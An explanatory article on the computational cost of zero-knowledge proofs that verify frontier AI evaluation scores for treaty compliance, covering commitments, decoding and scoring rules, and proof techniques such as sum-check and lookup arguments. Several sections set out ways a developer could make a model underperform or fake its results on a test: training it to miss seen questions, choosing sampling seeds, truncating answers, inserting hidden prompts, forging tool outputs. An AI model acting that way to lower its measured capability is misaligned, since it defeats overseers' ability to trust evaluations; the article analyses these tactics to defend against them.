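# The computational cost of zero-knowledge proofs for evaluation runs on frontier AI models

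## What it means to prove an evaluation run

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Cryptographers have studied such proofs since the 1980s and more recently began to apply them to neural networks. An evaluation run is the full set of prompts, answers and scores behind a model's test result. Proving a run means proving that a model with secret weights, the billions of numbers set by training, gave certain answers to certain questions, and that those answers earn a certain score. An outsider can then believe the score without seeing the model. However, making the proof takes far more computation than running the model, and for large models the gap has usually been wide enough to make such proofs impractical.

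### Why a reported score is hard to believe

Several groups have proposed international agreements to slow or halt AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs. Verification is central to their plan because the parties do not trust each other. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification in general terms as one party being able to attest to the actions of another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, says that whether an agreement is politically possible may depend on whether states can tell if others comply.

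An agreement could require training of stronger models to stop once any model scores above an agreed threshold on a test of some dangerous capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives a rule of this type as an example (a model "scores below Y on a specific risk evaluation") and lists checking evaluation results among the things a verification regime has to achieve. It also notes that a correctly verified score may still be a poor guide to the danger that worried the negotiators, which is a problem for the test's designers.

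Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and a developer reports 48. If the true figure is 63, the developer gains more months of training while its rivals believe it is still below the threshold. A state that has fallen behind might benefit from falsely reporting 63 percent, because that would halt everyone's training. Rivals therefore have reason to doubt a reported score whether it is above or below the threshold.

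An outside party that doubts a reported result cannot check it by rerunning the test, because that requires the weights, and sharing the weights gives away the model. The test questions may also need protection. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen more contagious consists of prompts, often with reference answers, that should not be made public.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, described the problem for ordinary benchmarks. A developer runs a model f with secret weights W on a list of questions xᵢ and publishes the outputs f(xᵢ), or only the average score. A dishonest developer could invent either. They propose that the developer publish, with each output, a short fingerprint of W and a proof that the output came from running f with weights W on xᵢ. An inspector checks every proof,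 checks that they all contain the same fingerprint, and calculates the score. This requires no trust in the chip's maker, unlike a hardware enclave, which is a sealed part of a chip that signs a record of what it ran.

A zero-knowledge proof keeps the developer's secrets from the inspector, but it can't keep the questions from the developer, who needs them to run the model. Baker and colleagues observe that a party can cheat on tests more easily if it can see them. Using cryptography to fix the weights before the questions arrive removes the chance to retrain on those questions.

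### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Anna wants to convince Boris, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour. One is red and the other is green, but they are otherwise alike, and Boris suspects they are identical. He shows her one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. She can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty correct answers therefore give Boris strong evidence that the colours differ, without revealing which ball is red.

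Anna is the prover, the party that makes the proof, and Boris is the verifier, the party that checks it. In an evaluation run the developer is the prover, and the verifier is an inspector or another state. The example has the three properties that define a zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier rejects except with some small probability. The largest chance that a false statement passes is the soundness error, here 1 in 1,048,576.
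- Zero knowledge: the verifier gains nothing from the exchange except confidence in the statement. The formal test is whether Boris could have written out a convincing record of the whole conversation by himself. He could, since every answer he heard was something he already knew.

None of this explains yet how someone can check a very large computation without repeating it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model, shows the trick. Say the prover claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Redoing the product by the schoolbook method takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers r, compute A(Br) and Cr, and compare the two. That takes three products of a matrix with a column, about 50 million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results almost always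 differ. With integers modulo a prime near 2⁶¹, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most about 1 in 2⁶¹. (This check on its own is not zero-knowledge, since the verifier sees all three matrices. Real systems run checks of a similar kind on data that stay hidden.)

If the prover knows r before settling on C, it can build a false C that passes the check. The prover must therefore first commit to its data. A commitment is a short value, often a few dozen bytes, that the prover computes from the data and sends to the verifier. Finding different data that give the same value is computationally infeasible, and with some added randomness the value reveals nothing about the data. The prover can later open the commitment at chosen positions, revealing particular entries, or facts about them, with evidence that they match. The fingerprint in South and colleagues' scheme is a commitment to a model's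 weights. If the developer delivers it before the questions arrive, every later proof refers to the model as it was at that time.

Anna and Boris need 20 rounds of conversation, but a single message is better for a proof that several governments may want to check, possibly years apart. To replace the conversation with one message, the prover computes the random challenges itself by applying a hash function (a fixed scrambling function whose output nobody can control) to everything it has committed to so far. A cheating prover can then try many versions in private before sending one, so the soundness error has to be far below one in a million. Designers commonly aim for about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less.

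The result is usually called a zkSNARK, a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and takes far less work to check than the computation it covers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) notes that in the best systems neither the length of the proof nor the checking time depends on the size of the computation. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against a cheating prover with realistic computing power. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must have the weights, not just show that suitable weights exist.

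A proof of this kind covers only a computation, but many evaluations also depend on something outside it, such as a human judge who grades the answers or a website the model consults. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, showed that in a standard idealised model of cryptography no general method can prove such computations in zero knowledge, even if both sides work much longer than the computation itself took. Their solution is to have the judge or the website cryptographically sign each reply. The prover can then treat the signed replies as inputs, which makes a zero-knowledge proof possible.

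### What a language model computes when it answers

The work needed to prove a computation depends on the number and kind of operations in it. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies the list by matrices of weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens (a step called attention), and applies some functions that are neither additions nor multiplications. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A forward pass is one run of the network over a sequence of tokens. Leaving attention aside, it takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token.

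Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks in each layer and sends each token through a few of them. The weights a token uses are called the active parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total and roughly 17 billion active per token, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion in total and about 32 billion active. The prover's arithmetic per token grows with the active parameters, but the commitment has to cover all the parameters, and a long text will eventually send tokens through most of the blocks.

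A model produces an answer in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt in one forward pass, handling all tokens in parallel. It then generates the answer one token at a time: it picks a token, appends it, and computes the scores for the next one, until the answer ends. These steps cannot run in parallel because each needs the token chosen in the previous step, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand steps.

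Checking a finished answer has no such constraint. Attention in these models looks only backwards, so the scores at any position depend on the tokens up to that position and on nothing later. Feed in the entire transcript, meaning the prompt with the model's complete answer, and a single forward pass yields at every position the same scores that the model had in front of it when it chose the next token. If the developer used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, what remains is to confirm that each token of the answer had the highest score at the position before it. (Rounding on real chips can differ slightly between the two ways of running the model. Arithmetic on whole numbers, which provers use, avoids this only if the original answer came from the same whole-number model.)

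South and colleagues made a separate proof for each generated token and noted that these proofs can run in parallel, since the answer already exists. But if each proof starts again from the beginning of the text, a 24-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer requires proofs over a total of 523,500 token positions, while one pass over the transcript covers 1,023. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of the field that includes original measurements, reports that newer systems prove the whole generated sequence at once to avoid this repetition.

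South and colleagues also point out that the developer can run the evaluation at normal speed, keep the inputs and outputs, and make the proofs afterwards. They call this "predict, then prove". Under a treaty, the score could be known weeks before the proof is finished. The delay would depend on how much computation the proof takes.

### Five costs, and the trouble with "time per proof"

Most discussions focus on prover time, the processor time it takes to make the proof. The overhead ratio is prover time divided by the processor time for running the model normally. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* puts this ratio at typically 1,000 or more for SNARKs. Xia and colleagues attribute part of the overhead to number formats. AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit values, while proof systems compute with whole numbers modulo a prime that is 31 to 64 bits wide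 in some designs and about 256 in others. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value the model produced.

Those intermediate values form the trace, which determines the second requirement, prover memory. In one fine-tuning system that Xia and colleagues describe, proving a single training step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, some 200 times the size of the weights at 16 bits each. The proof fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor only because the prover handles one layer at a time. Too little memory can make a proof impossible rather than just slow. In their own measurements, a 13-billion-parameter configuration exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte processor but ran to completion on an 80-gigabyte one.

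Proof size is the amount of data the developer must send and the inspector must store. In Xia and colleagues' survey, proofs for language models answering prompts range from under 200 kilobytes to about 8 megabytes. Verifier time, the time to check one proof, ranges from milliseconds to seconds. Both are small compared with the resources needed to generate a proof, but they multiply over an evaluation run of thousands of prompts if each transcript has its own proof.

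One-time commitment time is the time it takes to commit to the weights before the model receives any questions. It took 156 to 554 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters in VeriLoRA, a prover for fine-tuning, and takes about 39 minutes in FlashProve, the prototype for a 400-billion-parameter model that Anthropic released in November 2026. The developer commits once per model, so a long evaluation run spreads this time over many questions, but changing even one weight requires a new commitment.

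Papers often report a time per proof, which means little without the model, the number of tokens the proof covers and the hardware. In Xia and colleagues' table, the system zkGPT proves an inference in 21.8 seconds, while zkLLM takes 803 seconds. But the zkLLM proof covers 2,048 tokens and the zkGPT proof apparently covers 32, a number Xia and colleagues inferred from the size of the matrices. Per token, zkLLM therefore takes 0.39 seconds and zkGPT takes 0.68, even though zkGPT's model, GPT-2, is about a hundred times smaller than zkLLM's. However, zkGPT ran on an ordinary server processor and zkLLM on a data-centre graphics processor. Xia and colleagues warn that the entries also differ in security level and number format and are not directly comparable.

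A proof of a forward pass over a prompt establishes only one next token. To prove a thousand-token answer, the pass must run over the full transcript, and the proof must include a check on how each token was chosen.

### The judgement that the method is impractical

Writers on AI governance have mostly described zero-knowledge proofs as promising in principle but impractical at the scale of frontier models. Much of that judgement concerned training. Shavit wrote in 2023 that such techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs", citing long sequences of updates to billion-parameter models as an example. In March 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* noted that proofs of large-scale neural network training had seemed impractical until very recently. A few months later, Baker and colleagues put the overhead for training at about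 5×10⁵, with the loss of secrecy about the model's architecture, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. At that ratio, proving one month of training would occupy the same machines for about 40,000 years.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, writing in June 2026, agree that this describes existing systems but deny that it holds for zero-knowledge proofs in general. They attribute it to two design choices. Existing systems convert the model into exact whole-number arithmetic, so the proof concerns a different computation from the one the chips performed. They also prove every operation of each training step, which is impractical over millions of steps. In the researchers' own design, the trainer commits to the data, architecture and starting weights in advance, and publishes commitments to selected intermediate values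 during training. Devices on the network independently record the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the trainer proves only samples from those steps, in the floating-point arithmetic that the chips used.

The paper estimates that the trainer's overhead would be in single-digit percentages and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. These are design estimates, and thirteen problems remain open. The percentage covers the extra work during training but not the work of generating proofs when the auditor requests them. The design is also limited to dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and to the first and largest phase of training. The paper makes a fair case that the figure of 5×10⁵ is not a fundamental limit, but it does not provide a measured alternative.

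An evaluation run consists of forward passes over transcripts and involves no training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues themselves regard the conversion to whole numbers as acceptable for such runs. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, also distinguishes checking what a model is used for from checking how it was trained, and considers checking training arguably harder.

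Even for inference, assessments from early 2026 were discouraging. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (March 2026) concluded that full proofs for machine learning models "still appear to be infeasible". *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) acknowledged that such proofs give a stronger guarantee than hardware attestation, but found a substantial gap between what they can handle and large language models. It recommended hardware attestation for now. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, an undated document on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site, lists zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B", behind evaluation on isolated machines.

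On treaties, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests only that such proofs could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. A month later, on 1 December 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification* by David (in Somerville) (2026) still judged the technical tools for verifying a pause not ready to deploy. Both assessments came out before FlashProve.

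## Writing down the claim to be proved

Before anyone can price a proof, the developer and the inspector have to agree on what it should prove. Anthropic designed FlashProve to show that a committed model produced a given response. A test score needs more than that, because it also depends on the questions, on how the model chose its words and on how someone marked the answers. The full claim looks like this:

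> The model with weight commitment C, given prompts x₁ to xₙ and following decoding rule D, produced answers y₁ to yₙ, and scoring rule S gives these answers an average score of 48 percent.

The developer can change the score by exploiting any of these parts that the claim leaves out. But every part the proof has to cover adds computation, so much of the total depends on how the claim is worded. An inspector could check some parts directly with almost no computation.

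### An early version, with one proof per example

South and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such a claim end to end for arbitrary models. The developer exports the model in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. The ezkl toolkit turns the file into constraints, equations that hold only if every step of the computation is correct. It then generates a large proving key for the developer and a verification key of a few kilobytes for the inspector. The developer uses the proving key to make one proof per example.

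Of the ways to package these proofs, putting them all in one file takes the least computation. The inspector can then use the outputs to calculate the score and check other things, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on some groups of people. However, anyone with the file can also use the outputs to train a model that imitates the original. The developer can instead make a further proof that all the individual proofs are valid, but this takes more computation and still reveals the outputs. A custom version can calculate the score inside the further proof and reveal only the score, but someone has to write and audit a new version for each kind of output.

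The researchers tried eight models. A support vector machine, a random forest and a small multilayer network each took under three seconds to prove. The other five show how the cost grows:

| Model | Parameters | Operations per run | Time per proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | not given | 0.1 s | 715 KB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 69,000 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
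| LSTM (an older design for text and other sequences) | 29,000 | 950,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 12.6 million | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 51.4 million | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

Proving time depends on the number of operations rather than the number of parameters. The image generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT but took a twentieth of the time to prove. Memory was a tighter limit than time. The main test machine had ten processor cores, a terabyte of memory and no graphics processor, and nanoGPT's proving key alone would fill a fifth of that memory. Verification never took more than 2.7 seconds.

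South and colleagues ran nanoGPT on a sample of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. With one proof per generated token and 100 tokens per answer, the whole benchmark would require 16,400 proofs, which would take about 528 days on one such machine. They called their system "extremely slow" and accepted that it could not handle frontier models.

The design has held up better than the figures for its computing requirements. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B on a 4,096-token text in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That model is about 130,000 times the size of nanoGPT. The proof is not zero-knowledge, because an outsider could reconstruct the weights from about 19,000 such proofs. FlashProve hides the weights, and Pogorelec puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times a normal run.

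### Fixing the model and the prompts

A commitment to the weights does not fully identify a model, because the same weights give different answers with different rounding or with different tables in place of functions such as exponentials. Solberg therefore adds a fingerprint of every constant outside the weights, and warns that the party under inspection must never supply this fingerprint, since that party could then choose the tables. The two sides can still agree on a public program and keep only the weights secret. This reveals the architecture, at least in outline, as South and colleagues' system also does.

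Prompts can be public, or they can be known only to the developer and hidden even from the governments that later check the proof. South and colleagues suggest publishing only a hash of the test set. Two proofs with the same hash show that two models were run on the same test, and a regulator could keep a private test as a standard. But a score on an unknown test means little by itself. South and colleagues propose separate proofs about the properties of the test set. For a treaty, it may be simpler to let a few cleared inspectors from each side read the questions and vouch for the hash.

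Hiding the prompts costs little computation. The proof has to show that the tokens entering the model match the hash. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds to prove the constraints for one step of the hash function BLAKE3, which takes in 64 bytes. A 1,000-token prompt at four bytes per token needs 63 steps, or less than a fifth of a millisecond. (Committing to the intermediate values of the hash costs extra, and Solberg has not measured that part.)

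Text that the developer adds is the harder problem. If the developer put the instruction "answer like a beginner" in front of every question, the proof would still be valid, but for a different claim. Solberg's verifier guards against this by converting the text to tokens itself and requiring the full sequence, including any system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text). An inspector who cannot see the tokens cannot do this, so the proof must show that each input consists only of an agreed template and a committed question.

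### Fixing how the model chooses its words

Even for greedy decoding, which looks like the easiest rule to prove, the claim has to define the arithmetic exactly and specify how to break ties. The prompt and weights determine the answer only in theory, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In one test, 1,000 greedy runs of the same prompt through a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers, because rounding on real chips depends on the order of operations. In practice, defining the arithmetic exactly means using a whole-number version of the model. For ties, Solberg's rule takes the candidate that comes first in the vocabulary.

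Developers often run models with sampling instead, where a random number decides among the likely tokens. Whoever controls that number has some control over the score. If a model solves a problem 63 percent of the time, for example, five runs have a 90 percent chance of including at least one failure. A developer who wants the model to fail can then submit a failed run with a valid proof.

Solberg prevents this with a seed that the developer does not choose. The inspector sends a fresh random number, and the seed is a hash of that number, the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding rule. The seed and a token's position determine that token's random number. If three candidates have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent and the token's random number is 0.6, the model must output the second candidate, because 0.6 falls between 0.5 and 0.8. The proof must calculate these probabilities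 for the entire vocabulary, which takes at least 152,064 table lookups per generated token for Qwen2.5-32B. That is well under one percent of the roughly 43 million lookups per token in Solberg's largest proof, so sampling should add little computation.

A developer could still refuse to answer, blame a crash and keep asking for a new random number until it gets one it likes. Solberg suggests counting refusals, or sending the number only once the developer is obliged to answer. A treaty could also count missing answers against the developer, which means counting them as correct on a test of dangerous capabilities.

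The rule must also define where an answer ends. Otherwise the beginning of any valid answer would also count as valid, and a developer could cut each answer off just before the solution. In Solberg's claim, an answer must end with a stop token or at an agreed maximum length, and no stop token may appear earlier. FlashProve has no such rule, according to Solberg, and does not check sampling. By default it checks one greedy token. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice.

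### One letter or three thousand tokens

Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions, need only one output token per question. If the prompt has P tokens and the output has G, the proof must cover P + G − 1 positions, since the last output token is never fed back in as input. A 300-token question with a one-letter answer takes 300 positions. If the model generates 3,000 tokens of reasoning and answer instead, the proof must cover 3,299 positions, about 11 times as many.

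Proving time can grow faster than the number of tokens because attention compares each token with all earlier ones. Solberg's prover took 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens each, but 398 seconds for a single text of the same total length.

Proving a model's answer to a long question takes a lot of computation even when the answer is short. *Maverick* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that verifying the proof takes about 21 seconds more. Nearly all of that work goes into the prompt. One-letter answers also leave the model no room to reason in writing, so a multiple-choice test may take less work to prove but understate what the model can do.

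### Scoring the answers

If the inspector may see the answers, the proof does not have to cover scoring. The inspector can compare the answers with the answer key, run the submitted code, or have an openly available model grade them, all with no more computation than usual. In a test of weapons knowledge, correct answers are themselves dangerous, so the inspector should not see them and the proof has to cover the scoring as well.

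Exact match takes the least computation to prove, since the proof only has to compare a few tokens with a committed answer key and count the matches. Scores based on the model's probabilities also take little computation to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) describes a protocol in which an auditor picks texts and the developer proves how well a committed model predicts them. The model's final layer, which produces the probabilities, accounts for only 0.1 to 1.5 percent of the proving time. Further arithmetic on those probabilities adds little, but a score that needs a second run of a model requires a proof of that run too. In this protocol, the auditor also sets a range of acceptable scores in advance. If a treaty only requires the score to be below a threshold, the proof could confirm that it is and keep the exact figure secret.

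HumanEval is harder because its score depends on whether the model's code works. South and colleagues note that if the answers are public, the inspector only needs proof that the committed model wrote the code. To hide the code, the developer must prove that the tokens came in the right order and that the program ran correctly and gave the right output. The developer can do this with a zkVM, a simulated processor whose steps can be proved, but the computation required then depends on how long the program runs as well as on the language model.

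Open-ended answers often need a second model as judge. Suppose the judge reads 500 tokens of marking instructions, the 300-token question and the 3,000-token answer, then outputs a one-token verdict. It processes 3,800 positions, compared with 3,299 for the original answer. If the judge is the same size as the model being evaluated, grading more than doubles the computation to be proved. A smaller judge needs less computation but may grade worse. The judge also needs its own weight commitment and decoding rule, or the developer could substitute a stricter judge to lower the score. A human judge can sign each verdict instead, in the way Chiesa and colleagues proposed, which removes the need for a second proof.

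### Tasks with tools

Some tests have the model act as an agent, issuing commands to programs or websites, reading the results and deciding what to do next. The transcript includes these results, but the model did not write them, so a proof about the model gives no evidence that they are real. A developer who wanted the agent to fail could insert "connection refused" after every command.

Each result therefore needs its own evidence. *VET Your Agent* (2025) allows notarised records of encrypted web connections, trusted hardware and succinct cryptographic proofs. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each tool result a proof that it came over a real web connection or that a zkVM ran the program. It then proves the model's part of the entire transcript in one forward pass. Proving took 0.40 seconds per token for GPT-2 on a 512-token transcript, and 99.74 seconds in total for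 a run of a coding assistant. GPT-2 is far too weak for serious agent work, so these times are more informative about the method than about the cost of proving a test run on a frontier model.

A record of a web connection shows what a site sent, but the developer might own the site. A closed test environment is safer because both sides commit to its files and programs beforehand, and a zkVM proves what each command returned. Agent tasks still take a lot of computation to prove, because text the model reads takes about as much as text it writes. An agent that opens a 50,000-token log file adds 50,000 positions to the proof. If the agent's software deletes old text to make room, a single forward pass no longer matches the input the model received, and the developer has to prove the stretches between deletions separately.

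### Who commits first

In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the auditor announces the scoring rule, the developer fixes the program and commits to the weights, and the auditor then reveals the test texts. They chose this order so that a developer could not train the model on the test to raise its score. Under a treaty, a developer may want a lower score. If it saw the questions first, it could train the model to get some of them wrong and then commit to the weakened version. Every proof would be valid, but the score would be for the weakened model instead of the original.

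Committing to the weights first prevents this but leaves the inspector free to choose questions afterwards. A rival that wanted a halt could try out questions on a public version of the model and pick the ones it answers well. To rule out both kinds of cheating, the inspector can commit to the questions before the developer commits to the weights, and open that commitment afterwards:

1. Both sides agree on the program, the decoding rule and the scoring rule.
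2. The inspector commits to the prompts without revealing them.
3. The developer commits to the weights.
4. The inspector reveals the prompts and sends the random number for the seed.
5. The developer runs the test and commits to the transcripts.

The developer has to commit to the weights before learning the random number. Solberg's seed depends on the weight commitment, so a developer who already knew the number and the prompts could keep changing one unimportant weight until the seed gave poor answers.

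This order protects only questions that the developer has not seen, so it does not help with a published benchmark. It protects a private test only once, because the developer can train the next model on the questions. Each new weight commitment therefore needs new questions, which may be harder to supply than computing power in a subject such as pathogens, where few people can write them. No order of commitments, and no proof, shows that the developer tested the model at its best.

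The commitment to the transcripts matters most if the inspector plans to check only a random sample. The developer must then commit to every transcript before the inspector draws the sample, or it could prepare honest answers only for the chosen questions.

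## Converting a transformer into arithmetic that can be proved

Once both sides agree on the claim, the developer has to rewrite the model in arithmetic that a proof system can handle. A language model computes with floating-point numbers, which store a few significant digits and an exponent, and it uses exponentials, divisions and square roots. A proof system can only add and multiply whole numbers modulo a prime p, keeping the remainder after dividing by p. How the developer rewrites the model determines most of the computation the proof requires.

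Working with remainders could also let a dishonest prover cheat, because a false statement about ordinary integers can be true modulo p. For example, 3 × 34 equals 1 modulo 101, because 102 leaves a remainder of 1. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), the first specialised prover for large language models, avoids this by using a prime of about 254 bits, far larger than any value in the model. Solberg uses a prime just below 2³¹, which fits in one machine word and makes arithmetic much faster. But a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, which is close to the limit, so every step in Solberg's system has a proved bound that keeps it from wrapping around. Before one of these bounds was added during development, a random search found false values that would have passed.

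### Proving a matrix product with sum-check

The obvious way to prove a matrix product uses one constraint for each multiplication. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and each entry takes n multiplications, so the proof needs about n³ constraints. At n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion constraints for one matrix product, and a large model computes hundreds of them in a single pass.

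The random-column check described earlier takes only about n² steps, but the verifier has to read the matrices. The sum-check protocol gives a similar saving when the matrices are hidden. Many provers for neural networks use a version of this protocol for matrix products that Justin Thaler published in 2013.

The protocol starts by extending each matrix to positions that don't exist in it. If the rows and columns of a 2-by-2 matrix M are numbered 0 and 1, its extension M̃ is:

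M̃(x, y) = (1−x)(1−y)·M₀₀ + (1−x)y·M₀₁ + x(1−y)·M₁₀ + xy·M₁₁

When x and y are 0 or 1, the formula gives an entry of M. Anywhere else it gives a weighted mix of all four entries, so changing one entry changes the value at almost every position. (In a larger matrix, each binary digit of the row or column number has its own variable.) If C = AB, the following holds for every u and v, with k running over the columns of A:

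C̃(u, v) = Σₖ Ã(u, k) · B̃(k, v)

For example, let p = 101, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

1. The verifier picks u = 2 and v = 3 at random. The formula gives C̃(2, 3) = 38 − 66 − 172 + 300 = 100.
2. The prover mixes the rows of A with weights −1 and 2, which gives (5, 6), and the columns of B with weights −2 and 3, which gives (8, 10). The sum 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 is 100, as it should be.
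3. The prover sends the polynomial g(x) = (5 + x)(8 + 2x) = 40 + 18x + 2x². Its factors are 5 and 8 at x = 0, and 6 and 10 at x = 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks x = 4 at random and computes g(4) = 144, or 43 modulo 101. It remains to confirm that Ã(2, 4) = 9 and B̃(4, 3) = 16, whose product is 144.

If the prover had changed the 50 in C to 51, C̃(2, 3) would be 106, or 5 modulo 101, and the prover would have to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so with a probability of at least 99/101, the false polynomial differs from the true one at the random x. The prover would then need a false value for A or B, which the commitments would expose. Solberg draws the random values from a set of about 2¹²⁴, which makes the chance of missing the change negligible.

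For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, step 3 takes 12 rounds, each of which halves the length of the lists of numbers. Nearly all the work is in step 2, which takes n² multiplications to mix the rows of A and another n² to mix the columns of B. The total is about 34 million multiplications, compared with about 69 billion for the matrix product itself. The prover still has to compute C, but does so in the ordinary way, without constraints.

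The saving is larger when many tokens share a weight matrix. The largest matrices within the layers of Qwen2.5-32B, the model in Solberg's main tests, have 5,120 by 27,648 entries. Multiplying 4,096 tokens by such a matrix takes 580 billion multiplications. Sum-check has to mix about 142 million weights and 21 million activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). Doubling the number of tokens doubles only the number of activations.

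These counts leave out some practical overhead. Qu, Sun and colleagues found in *zkGPT* that the usual implementation often needs about four multiplications per matrix entry, partly because it pads each dimension with zeros up to a power of two. Their version skips the zeros and calculates common products in advance, which is possible because the entries are small integers. The main computation is then one addition per entry, which they estimate makes the protocol nearly ten times faster.

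Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, gets the same reduction another way. The method multiplies the entries of the matrix product by successive powers of a random number *z* and adds them up, so that one equation covers the whole product. For an *a* × *n* input and an *n* × *b* weight matrix, this needs on the order of *an* + *nb* constraints instead of *anb*.

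### Committing to the trace and opening the weights

Sum-check ends with two claimed values that still have to be proved, Ã(2, 4) and B̃(4, 3) in the example. In a transformer, A usually holds activations that an earlier step produced. The prover turns the claim about A into a claim about that earlier step and continues backwards through the network until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows.

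B usually holds weights, so the prover has to open the weight commitment at the random position, where the value combines every weight in the matrix. Each proof must therefore process all the weights the computation uses, even if the text is only a few tokens long. In a mixture-of-experts model, the prover can skip the blocks that no token went through. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), its prover never reads those blocks, and the prover's work grows with the number of weights used.

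The trace takes more work than the weights for long texts, because it is different for every text and the prover has to commit to it from scratch. Solberg's prover encodes each list of values as a list twice as long, in which a change to any value affects many positions, and then hashes the result. For a text of 16,384 tokens, it commits to about 600 billion values, mostly the results of steps that sum-check cannot handle alone, such as rounding. It doesn't need to commit to raw matrix products and attention scores, because sum-check ties them to committed values.

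### Using tables for everything else

Arithmetic modulo a prime has no useful notion of "greater than", and its division does not produce fractions. Modulo 101, half of 7 is 54, because 2 × 54 = 108. A transformer needs both, and it also needs functions that are neither sums nor products:

- Normalisation divides a token's activations by the square root of their average square, to keep them in a steady range.
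- Softmax turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using exponentials and a division.
- Activation functions bend the values between two matrix products. ReLU, the simplest, replaces negative numbers with zero.
- Rounding brings the large results of integer products back to a few bits.

Older methods proved these steps bit by bit. To show that a number was below 65,536, the prover committed to its 16 binary digits and proved that each was 0 or 1. In *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024) called non-linear functions the primary bottleneck in proving inference. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) still list them as a source of substantial computing and memory overhead.

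Most recent systems use lookup arguments, which prove that every value comes from an agreed table. Suppose a layer needs e⁻ˣ, in hundredths, for six secret inputs: 0, 2, 1, 0, 3 and 0. The table has four rows, and the prover counts how often it uses each one:

| Input x | Output y | Times used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3 |
| 1 | 37 | 1 |
| 2 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

The prover commits to the six inputs, the six outputs and the counts. The verifier then picks a random number α and merges each pair into the single number x + αy. With α = 10, the rows become 1000, 371, 142 and 53. Finally, the verifier picks a random β, and the prover shows that:

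Σᵢ 1/(β + xᵢ + αyᵢ) = 3/(β + 1000) + 1/(β + 371) + 1/(β + 142) + 1/(β + 53)

The sum on the left runs over the six pairs that the layer used. If the prover had written 15 instead of 14 for the input 2, the left side would include 1/(β + 152), and no counts on the right could make the two sides equal, except at a few values of β. Both sides are sums, so the prover can use sum-check to prove them without showing which rows the layer used. The work grows with the number of lookups plus the number of rows in the table.

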